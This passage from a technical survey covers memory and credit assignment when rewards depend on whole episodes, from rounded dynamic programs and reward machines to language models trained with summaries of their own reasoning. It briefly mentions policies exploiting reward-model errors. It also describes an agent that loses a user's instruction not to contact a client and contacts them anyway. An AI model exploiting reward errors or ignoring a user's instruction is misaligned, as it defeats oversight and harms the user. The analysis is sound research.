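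In general, a total can take far too many values for a table, because almost every history may have a slightly different one. Chatterji and colleagues solve this by rounding. Their method is the approximate dynamic program that makes their second algorithm fast enough to run in polynomial time, for problems where every feature is a sum over steps. It tracks three totals, because the agent plans with an inflated score:

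min{ μ(W) + U, 1 } + T

Here W is the weighted sum of features that predicts the label, U is the total bonus for uncertainty about the reward, and T is the total bonus for rarely tried actions.

1. It chooses a number ζ that no total exceeds in size, and divides the range from −ζ to ζ into m = ⌈12H²ζ/ε⌉ equal intervals, where ε is the loss the designer will accept. The midpoint of an interval stands for every total inside it.
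2. For the last step, it goes through every state and every combination of three midpoints. It tries each action, adds the action's contributions to the three totals, computes the inflated score, and stores the best action and its value.
3. For the step before, it again adds each action's contributions and finds the intervals that contain the new totals. It looks up the stored value for each possible next state, averages these values using the transition probabilities, and stores the best action and its value.
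4. It repeats this back to the first step.

During the episode, the agent keeps the exact totals and rounds them only to look up its next action.

Each interval is ε/(6H²) wide, so rounding three totals changes the value by at most ε/(2H²) at each step. The interval width has to shrink as 1/H² because these errors add up over the remaining steps and the agent can lose value at each of its H decisions. Chatterji and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most ε.

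The table has S·m³ entries for each step, where S is the number of states. This is polynomial in H and 1/ε but still very large. With H = 10, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.1, m is 12,000 and each state needs 1.7 × 10^12 entries per step, or about 14 terabytes at eight bytes each. Setting ζ = 1 is optimistic, because the bonuses for rarely tried actions can add up to 18 in ten steps. With ζ = 18, each state needs about 10^16 entries per step.

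The total T is unnecessary. It lies outside the cap, so it is an ordinary additive reward, and the amount already collected cannot change which action is best. The recursion can add each bonus in T as it occurs, which leaves two totals and 144 million entries per state and step in the first example.

If the agent knows the reward and the transition probabilities, it needs no bonuses and can plan with W alone. The model of Elahi and colleagues has a weight vector for each of its K levels, so the agent would need to track more than W. If the model's features were sums over steps, the agent would have to track K − 1 totals, because only differences between the levels' weighted sums affect the score.

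### Rounding the rewards instead of the totals

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, study an agent that should copy an expert's attitude to risk as well as the expert's average result. The agent therefore has to reproduce the whole probability distribution of the expert's total reward. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move the totals to turn one distribution into the other. They show that in a problem with only three steps, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, every Markovian policy can be off by at least 0.5.

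Lazzati and Metelli's solution is a policy that depends on the state, the step number and the total so far. It is the Markovian copy of the expert's policy, with the total added to the state. They prove that it has exactly the same distribution of final totals as the expert, however the expert uses the past. A policy with this memory therefore loses nothing for any score that depends only on the total, such as a logistic label or a pass mark.

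The number of possible totals stays small if each step's reward is first rounded to the nearest multiple of a number θ. Sums of rounded rewards are also multiples of θ, so the agent never has to round again. There are then only about H/θ possible totals, and the Wasserstein error is at most Hθ.

The loss is even smaller for a logistic label. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so the probability of a good label falls by at most Hθ/4. With ten steps (H = 10) and an acceptable loss of 0.1, θ can be 0.04. If the totals lie between −1 and 1, about 60 values are enough, compared with 12,000 in the grid of Chatterji and colleagues.

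The same approach would shrink the published table for the inflated score. One could round contributions to W to multiples of 0.02 and contributions to U to multiples of 0.005, and stop counting U at 1, since the cap makes any further increase irrelevant. The table would then have about 22,000 entries per state and step instead of 1.7 × 10^12, and the loss would still be at most 0.1. The size of the published table is therefore a poor measure of how hard the problem is, because a polynomial bound can be proved without keeping the table small.

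Planning for a known reward is feasible even for long episodes. With 64 cells, 50 steps, totals between −5 and 5, and θ = 0.001, the table has about 32 million entries and fits on a laptop. The loss is at most 0.0125.

Rounding the total is riskier with a sharp pass mark, because a tiny change can turn a pass into a fail. The slope then has no limit, so the guarantee no longer holds. But if every step earns a whole number of points, the agent can keep the exact total.

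A single total is also enough for some objectives that are not an average score. Ni and Lai study an agent that learns an additive reward from comparisons and then maximises its average total over the worst fraction α of episodes. This average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a random total X, it equals

max over b of [ b − (1/α) · average of max(b − X, 0) ]

For example, if X is 0 in 10% of episodes and 5 in the rest, the worst fifth of episodes averages 2.5. The formula gives the same number at b = 5, because the average shortfall below 5 is 0.5 and 5 − 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

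For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. It starts the episode with b in memory and subtracts each reward as it arrives, so the memory holds the amount still needed to reach b. Backward induction over pairs of state and needed amount finds an optimal policy for that b, and an outer search finds the best b.

### Memory as an automaton

A total works for scores that accumulate. For scores that depend on events and their order, computer scientists often describe the memory as a **finite automaton**. An automaton has a limited number of internal states, including a starting state, and a rule that gives the next internal state from the current one and the input. In the coin task, the inputs are "coin A", "coin B", "coin C" and "nothing", and the automaton has eight internal states, one for each combination of coins. If the agent had to collect the coins in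 a fixed order, four internal states would be enough.

The agent then plans over pairs of its own state and the automaton's. This idea dates to 1996, when Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove showed how a planner can work out the extra states from a reward written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent has visited A at some time in the past". Thiébaux and colleagues later developed methods that create the extra states only when the planner reaches them.

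Rohwedder and Zenklusen cite both works for the point that the extra states can greatly enlarge the problem. Each independent yes-or-no fact that must be remembered doubles the number of memory states. With twenty coins instead of three, the grid would have 67 million combinations of position and coins.

Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, are automata that also produce a reward at each transition. Because the agent knows the machine, it can learn more from each move. Walking from one cell to the next works the same way whichever coins the agent has, so it can use one move as an example for all eight memory states.

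Someone still has to choose the numerical rewards, and Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, try to avoid this. They use the automaton only to rank trajectories. One of their ranking rules gives each trajectory the value

w_s · (subgoals completed in the right order) − w_d · (distance to the next subgoal)

with w_s much larger than w_d. A trajectory that has completed two subgoals therefore ranks above one that has completed a single subgoal, even if the second ended right next to its next target. Their program fits a reward function to these rankings and trains a policy that sees the automaton's internal state. Only the order of the trajectories matters, so the designer doesn't have to calibrate a bonus for every event.

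Alinejad and colleagues report that their method often did better than reward machines in grid worlds and continuous tasks. The method uses no human rankings, so it doesn't test whether an automaton can describe what human raters care about. It also starts with a finished automaton, which is the hardest part to obtain when the only information is one score per episode.

The feature map can sometimes serve as this memory. In the coin task, three of the seven numbers in φ record which coins the agent has, and a program can compute them at any step. A designer who has written such a feature map already has a sufficient memory and only needs to include it in the policy's input.

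### Learning what to remember

If nobody knows what the score depends on, the agent can learn what to remember. The usual method is a recurrent policy, a neural network that updates an internal list of numbers at each step and uses that list to choose its action. The policy gradient works for it without change.

*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* uses a memory with only a few possible states, which makes it easier to analyse. At every step, the policy draws a new memory state with probabilities that depend on the old memory state, the last action and the new observation. It then draws an action with probabilities that depend only on the new memory state.

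The gradient formula treats the sampled memory update and the sampled action in the same way, so the memory update is in effect a second action. As in REINFORCE, the agent multiplies the derivative of the log-probability of what it did by the reward that follows. That log-probability is now the sum of a term for the memory update and a term for the action, so a single gradient estimate trains both. With an episode score, the only reward comes at the end, so the whole score multiplies every term.

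The signal and the corridor show how this works and where it can fail. Suppose the memory is one bit. The agent sets it to 1 with probability x after a red light and y after a blue one. In the corridor, it picks red with probability p if the bit is 1 and q if the bit is 0. Its expected score is

J = ½ + ½(x − y)(p − q)

The first factor measures how strongly the bit depends on the light, and the second measures how strongly the pick depends on the bit. If either is zero, the agent scores ½, as it would without a memory. If both are 1 or both are −1, it always scores 1. In the −1 case, the agent records red as 0 and reads the bit the other way round.

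The slope of J with respect to x is ½(p − q), so an agent that ignores its memory gets no signal about what to store. Nor does it get a signal to consult its memory if it stores nothing useful. If both factors are exactly zero, gradient ascent never changes the policy. Random starting values almost always avoid this, but progress is slow at first. With both factors at 0.1, the expected score is 0.505, which is hard to distinguish from ½ when episode scores are noisy.

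The paper proves that the average squared length of the gradient over K episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/√K or faster. The method therefore approaches points where the gradient is zero, but the proof doesn't rule out stopping at a poor one, such as a policy that ignores a useless memory. The paper leaves the conditions for reaching the best policy to future work.

Its experiments use five simulated tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

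| Task | What the agent can't see | Memory states |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | which of several identical-looking places it is in | 8 |
| Navigating hallways | its position, apart from any walls right next to it | 8 |
| Treating a patient | accumulated toxicity and resistance to treatment | 3 |
| Maintaining a machine | accumulated wear | 8 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | the cart's position and the pole's angle | 4 |

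The baselines were two versions of an earlier method that trains the memory to make predictions, for instance about future observations. Each method ran ten times on each task, for a million steps per run. The new method had the highest median result in all five tasks when each run was scored by its best evaluation. This measure is generous because it takes the highest of about a hundred evaluations per run, one every 10,000 steps, and it most favors methods whose results fluctuate.

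The results support training the memory for reward, but they don't show how much the memory itself contributed, because the experiments didn't include a policy without memory. None of the tasks involves a rater, and all except the cheese maze give rewards before the episode ends.

Another reason to expect predictive memory to do badly with episode scores is that it can leave out events that affect only the score. In the coin task, picking up a coin does not affect how the agent moves, so training a memory only to predict the next cell would not teach it to record the coins, even though the score depends on them.

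### Remembering a few moments

For some scores, a small memory can't recover the whole loss but may still recover part of it. Rohwedder and Zenklusen prove this for scores with diminishing returns. Their policy remembers only a few selected moments, although the exact memory for such a score may have to include every place visited so far.

To choose them, it numbers the moments of an episode, counting each state and each action separately. It then writes the current moment's number as a sum of powers of two, largest first, and uses the moments whose numbers are the running totals. The number 45 is 32 + 8 + 4 + 1, so at moment 45 the policy uses what happened at moments 32, 40, 44 and 45. At moment 46 it replaces 45 with 46 and keeps the other three. At moment 48 it needs only 32 and 48. The agent never needs a moment that it has already dropped, so it can update this memory during the episode.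 The selected moments are close together in the recent past and further apart earlier on.

Before the first episode, the algorithm solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its unknowns describe how likely the agent is to visit small groups of points in the same episode. The policy uses the solution to compute the probability of each next point given the points it remembers, and draws its action accordingly. An older algorithm for planning routes without randomness starts by guessing the midpoint. An agent whose moves can fail doesn't know where it will be halfway through, so Rohwedder and Zenklusen had to find a method that depends only on the past.

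If the policy remembers about log H moments, its expected score is at least on the order of 1/log H times the best possible. For any fixed δ > 0, remembering about 1/δ moments gives a guarantee of order 1/H^δ, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The best earlier guarantee for this general problem was of order 1/H, and nobody knew whether a policy with a short description could do better.

We can calculate this trade-off for the grid from the constants in the proof. A 50-step episode has 101 moments, including an artificial starting point, and the algorithm adds empty moments until the total is a power of a chosen base. For a smaller memory, it uses a base larger than 2.

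| Moments remembered, at most | Guaranteed share of the best score, about | Unknowns in the linear program, about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/30 | 7 × 10^11 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 3 × 10^15 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 10^29 |

The last column counts all groups of points, including impossible ones, but even a small fraction of 10^29 is far too many for any computer to handle. The result therefore shows what a short memory can achieve in principle. An eighth of the best score is also a low target in practice. In the survey of gorilla nests, policies with no memory did as well as history-dependent ones.

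### Testing whether memory helps

A practitioner can find out whether a particular task needs memory by training policies with and without it on the same reward model. Three policies are better than two:

- one that sees only the state;
- one that also sees the step number;
- one that also has a memory, such as the features of the episode so far or a recurrent network.

The difference between the first two policies shows how much a clock helps, and the difference between the last two shows how much remembering events helps. Without the middle policy, a benefit that came only from counting steps could be mistaken for a benefit of remembering events. All three should get the same number of simulated episodes and the same amount of tuning, and each should run from several random starting points. The final comparison should use new episodes, because comparing each policy's best score during training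 favours the policy whose scores fluctuate most.

If the reward model is additive, the test can't detect a need to remember events. The best policy for an additive reward needs only the state and the step number, so the third policy can't beat a well-trained second one, even if the raters' real scores depend heavily on the past. One should first check that the reward model can represent such a dependence, for example by comparing its predictions for two beginnings, each combined with the same two endings.

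If memory appears to make no difference, the policy may not have learned to use it, as in the corridor when the agent starts out ignoring its bit. Testing on a task with a known answer can reveal this. The three-cell dead end takes minutes to set up, and if a policy with memory can't solve it, results from a harder task are unlikely to be informative.

If memory appears to help, the policy without it may be stuck at a poor local optimum. One remedy is to restart its training from the Markovian copy of the policy with memory. If this closes the gap between the two policies, the gap came from optimization and not from the missing memory.

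The reward model's errors can also favour one policy. Its predictions are least reliable for behaviour that never occurred in the rated episodes, and a policy with memory can produce such behaviour. That policy also has more ways to exploit a mistake. Raters should therefore score episodes from all three policies, in random order and without knowing which policy produced them. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one level, 400 rated episodes per policy give a standard error of 0.07 levels for the difference between two policies. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 0.2 levels, but detecting a gap of 0.05 would require several thousand ratings per policy.

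## Does the problem arise when language models are trained on whole answers?

A language model writes text one **token** (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train these models on one score per answer, which may come from a program that checks the result of a maths problem or from a reward model fitted to people's preferences. The reward is Markovian in this case, even though the setup resembles the coin task with much longer episodes.

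In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this kind of training, Zhang (2026) maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto text generation. The state is the prompt plus all tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the state. The last state is therefore the complete text, and any score for the answer is a function of it. This is the construction that treats the whole history as the state. A rater may mark an essay down for its worst paragraph, which no sum of sentence scores can express, but the last state still contains that paragraph.

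The model also conditions each token on the whole state, which contains all the text so far. Its policy is therefore both Markovian and history-dependent, and the policy-class gap is zero. The length of the text gives the step number, so the policy can depend on that too.

The match is less exact for agents, which are language models that use tools to search the web or edit files. Their text includes whatever the tools return, but it may omit something that affects the score, such as a file that another program has changed. Zhang therefore treats these tasks as partially observable. But a policy can only use information the agent has received, and the full record contains all of it.

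### Almost no state comes up twice

The drawback of treating the text so far as the state is that there are so many states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of ten tokens. That is too many to list in a table of values or action probabilities, so a neural network has to generalise from the few texts it was trained on.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows how much this can slow learning. In its simplest task, an agent has to get through ten positions in a row, and a wrong action sends it back to the start. A small network given the current position learned the task within 30,000 steps, but one given the list of all previous actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

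They then trained language models on three kinds of puzzle, with a score of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, solved the puzzle after training.

| What the model reads | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| First board and all moves so far | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| All boards and moves so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
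| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

The current board contains everything that matters for the rest of the puzzle, so no policy can beat the best one in the last row. The model that also read the earlier boards could have ignored them, but it learned less well. Hiding the past can help, then, when the state is known to be sufficient. However, Yuan and Xie knew what the right state was, and they didn't let the models reason before a move. With reasoning, the models in the first row might have worked out the board for themselves.

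With so many states, training depends heavily on the starting model. Yuan and Xie cite a 2025 proof by Foster and colleagues about training that penalises departures from that model. It shows that, unless the penalty is strong, the learner must sample more answers the rarer good answers are at the start. A language model would also fail to find the right combination for a lock with 50 switches, unless its earlier training had already made that combination likely.

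### Spreading one score over thousands of tokens

Most current methods are based on REINFORCE. A common one, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's **advantage** is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. For example, if two answers out of eight are correct, those two get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

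As in plain REINFORCE, training penalises sound steps along with a wrong one, and the problem gets worse as answers get longer. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, writes about 23,000 tokens per problem in one maths competition, and that software agents in one setup averaged 131,000 tokens over 64 turns.

Finer-grained methods estimate the value of the text so far, which is the expected score if the model continues from there. A token's advantage is the change in value it causes. In the corridor example, such values were misleading because different histories could lead to the same state. Here each state has exactly one history, so its value is well defined and the only difficulty is estimating it.

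One way to estimate the expected score from a given point in an answer is to sample several continuations from that point and average their scores. This is easy for plain text, because the experimenter can feed the text so far back into the model. For an agent, the experimenter would also have to restore the files and web pages to their state at that point.

Training a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score takes less compute. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) added privileged information to the critic's prompt and found that this made credit for individual tokens more accurate and sped up learning.

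Such estimates can also serve as rewards for individual steps. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy are a valid step reward, whereas action values can lead to a worse policy. For text, the reason is that adding a token has no random effect, so the advantages along an answer add up to its score minus the value of the prompt. This preserves the ranking of answers to the same prompt. Adding up action values would count the expected final score again at every token.

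### Reasoning in chunks

Everything so far assumes that the model can read its whole past. But a standard model's computation grows with the square of the text's length, and every model has a **context window**, a maximum amount of text it can read at once. To write past that limit, the model has to drop some of the text, and then the policy no longer sees the full state.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) made this restriction part of the training. In its method, Delethink, the model first writes a chunk of about 8,000 tokens. Delethink then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the answer and the last 4,000, and the model writes another 4,000. Five chunks total 24,000 tokens.

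R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model, was trained on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each answer scored 1 if it reached the correct final result within the budget and 0 otherwise, and every token in every chunk of an answer had the same advantage. When the model happens to write down useful results near the end of a chunk, it succeeds more often, so training reinforces the habit.

Delethink scored higher on three maths competitions than the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. A model trained with only 8,000 tokens in total did 5.5 points worse than Delethink, so the later chunks were useful. Delethink kept improving with up to 128,000 tokens at test time, while the model with the full view levelled off near its training budget. After a further 150 training steps with a budget of 96,000 tokens, Delethink reached 49% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition,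 with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens.

The savings grow with the length of the solution. For solutions averaging about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with Delethink would take 7 months on one H100, a data-centre chip, compared with 27 with the full view. At 24,000 tokens, a training step took 215 seconds instead of 249. Below about 30,000 tokens, Delethink does more arithmetic than training with the full view, because it processes the carried-over text twice.

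The best policy that can see its whole past is at least as good as the best policy that can't, so Delethink's lead must come from how well the models learn. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that models reason better over short texts because they saw mostly short texts in their original training.

The policy also has memory, in the form of the 4,000 tokens of text it carries over. With a vocabulary of 100,000, those tokens can take up to 10^20,000 different values, whereas the coin task needed eight. The policy writes this text itself, so learning the policy includes learning what to store in memory.

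There is also a theoretical reason to expect little loss from deleting the working in maths. The question stays in view and nothing random happens, so by the result of Prajapat and colleagues, even a policy given only the question and the step number could write out the best answer. The deleted text contains no facts about the world, only working that the model could redo with more computation.

That drawback shows when the working is long or the memory very small. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, Delethink stayed behind throughout training, though it still improved on the original model. Aghajohari and colleagues also tested two larger models on crosswords in chunks, without training them to work that way. The models did about as well as they did with the full view on 7-by-7 grids, but worse on 14-by-14 grids, where the words already found may not fit in the carried-over text.

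A model working in chunks also has no count of how many it has used. Without training, models working in chunks of 2,000 tokens almost never finished within the budget. Lacking this count can also help. The model trained with the full view gained nearly four points when it ran in chunks, possibly because the visible text was always short, so it kept working.

### Summaries in place of leftovers

Later methods let the model write a summary instead of keeping the last few thousand tokens. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill 1.5B to decide when to stop, summarise and continue from only the question and the summary. All rounds share one score. The model reached 50.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 38.8% after ordinary training, and took 103 seconds per problem instead of 175. It also wrote about 5,000 more tokens per problem, so some of the gain may come from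 longer reasoning. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain was only two points.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the model's summaries with those of another model. This raised the AIME result from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards. One score per answer was thus enough to teach the model to write summaries that suited its own later reasoning.

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to reason from summaries of one or two paragraphs, using 16,000 tokens per problem. Its accuracy on a 2025 maths competition rose from 40% with that budget to nearly 70% with about 500,000 tokens. A summary of a few hundred words evidently holds enough information for the model to make progress on these problems.

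*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) reports that the chunked approach levels off at about 93% on the 2025 AIME with a long context. But it describes the approach as appending earlier answers to the context, which Delethink does not do, so the plateau is weak evidence about forgetting.

### Agents that compress their own history

An agent's past contains information it can't work out again, such as an error message or the contents of a web page. It may be able to look these up again, but that takes extra steps. Forgetting should therefore hurt an agent's performance more than it hurts the performance of a model solving maths problems.

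The cleanest measurement comes from *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-4B on web research and software repair, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Some agents had a context window of 128,000 tokens. Others had a window of 32,000 and could replace their history with a summary up to three times, for roughly the same total. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

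| Training | Window | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, no summaries | 128,000 | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| Task score, with summaries | 32,000 | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP, with summaries | 32,000 | 62.8 | 51.1 |

When the model was trained on the task score alone, the smaller window lowered results by 5.6 points in web research and 8.7 in software repair. With the same window, RECAP recovered most of the first loss and about half of the second, so at least that much was due to poor training rather than limited memory. The remaining point in web research is well within the variation between test runs. The remaining 4.4 points in software repair could be due to forgetting, or better training could reduce them further.

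RECAP adds a second training signal because the final score is a poor measure of any one summary, whose effect depends on many later actions. After each summary, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens when it sees the summary with those it assigns when it sees the text that the summary replaced. A summary gets more reward the less it changes these probabilities, and training also pulls later actions towards what the model would have done with the original text. Using both parts together worked better than using either alone.

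*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) uses a similar comparison to train only the summariser, without using any correct answers, and reports better accuracy on maths and puzzles. *ReSum* (2026) keeps the final score but branches each attempt at the points where the model summarises, which gives finer-grained credit than a single score per attempt.

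Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, show how much the quality of the summaries an agent uses as memory matters. They kept one software agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, and the share of solved tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to act and to write summaries, using one final score for both and a critic to assign credit to tokens. It solved 66.4% of the tasks, compared with 64.5% when they left the summaries out of training. Developers have since used the method to train GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters.

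Their agent also beat one trained with a 160,000-token window and no summaries, which solved 64.0%. But the agent with summaries could fill its 80,000-token window four times, so it could work for up to twice as long. The comparison therefore doesn't show that summarising is better than keeping the full history in the window.

### Would human scores change the result?

Nearly all of these experiments use a program to check the outcome. A maths checker checks only the final answer, and software tests run only on the finished code. What happened earlier in the episode helps the agent reach a good result, but it doesn't change which results count as good.

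A person who reads the whole record may also judge how the agent reached its result. Suppose a user says halfway through a long task that the agent must not contact a certain client. If the next summary omits this instruction, the agent may contact the client and get a low score even though it finishes the job. RECAP and Delethink always keep the original question in the context, but they keep a later instruction only if it is in the summary or the recent text they retain.

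A software test would not detect the omission, so training on test results doesn't reward the model for preserving such an instruction. RECAP's extra signal helps only if the instruction affects what the model does before the next summary, because the comparison stops there. The model could drop an instruction that becomes relevant later without any penalty from that signal.
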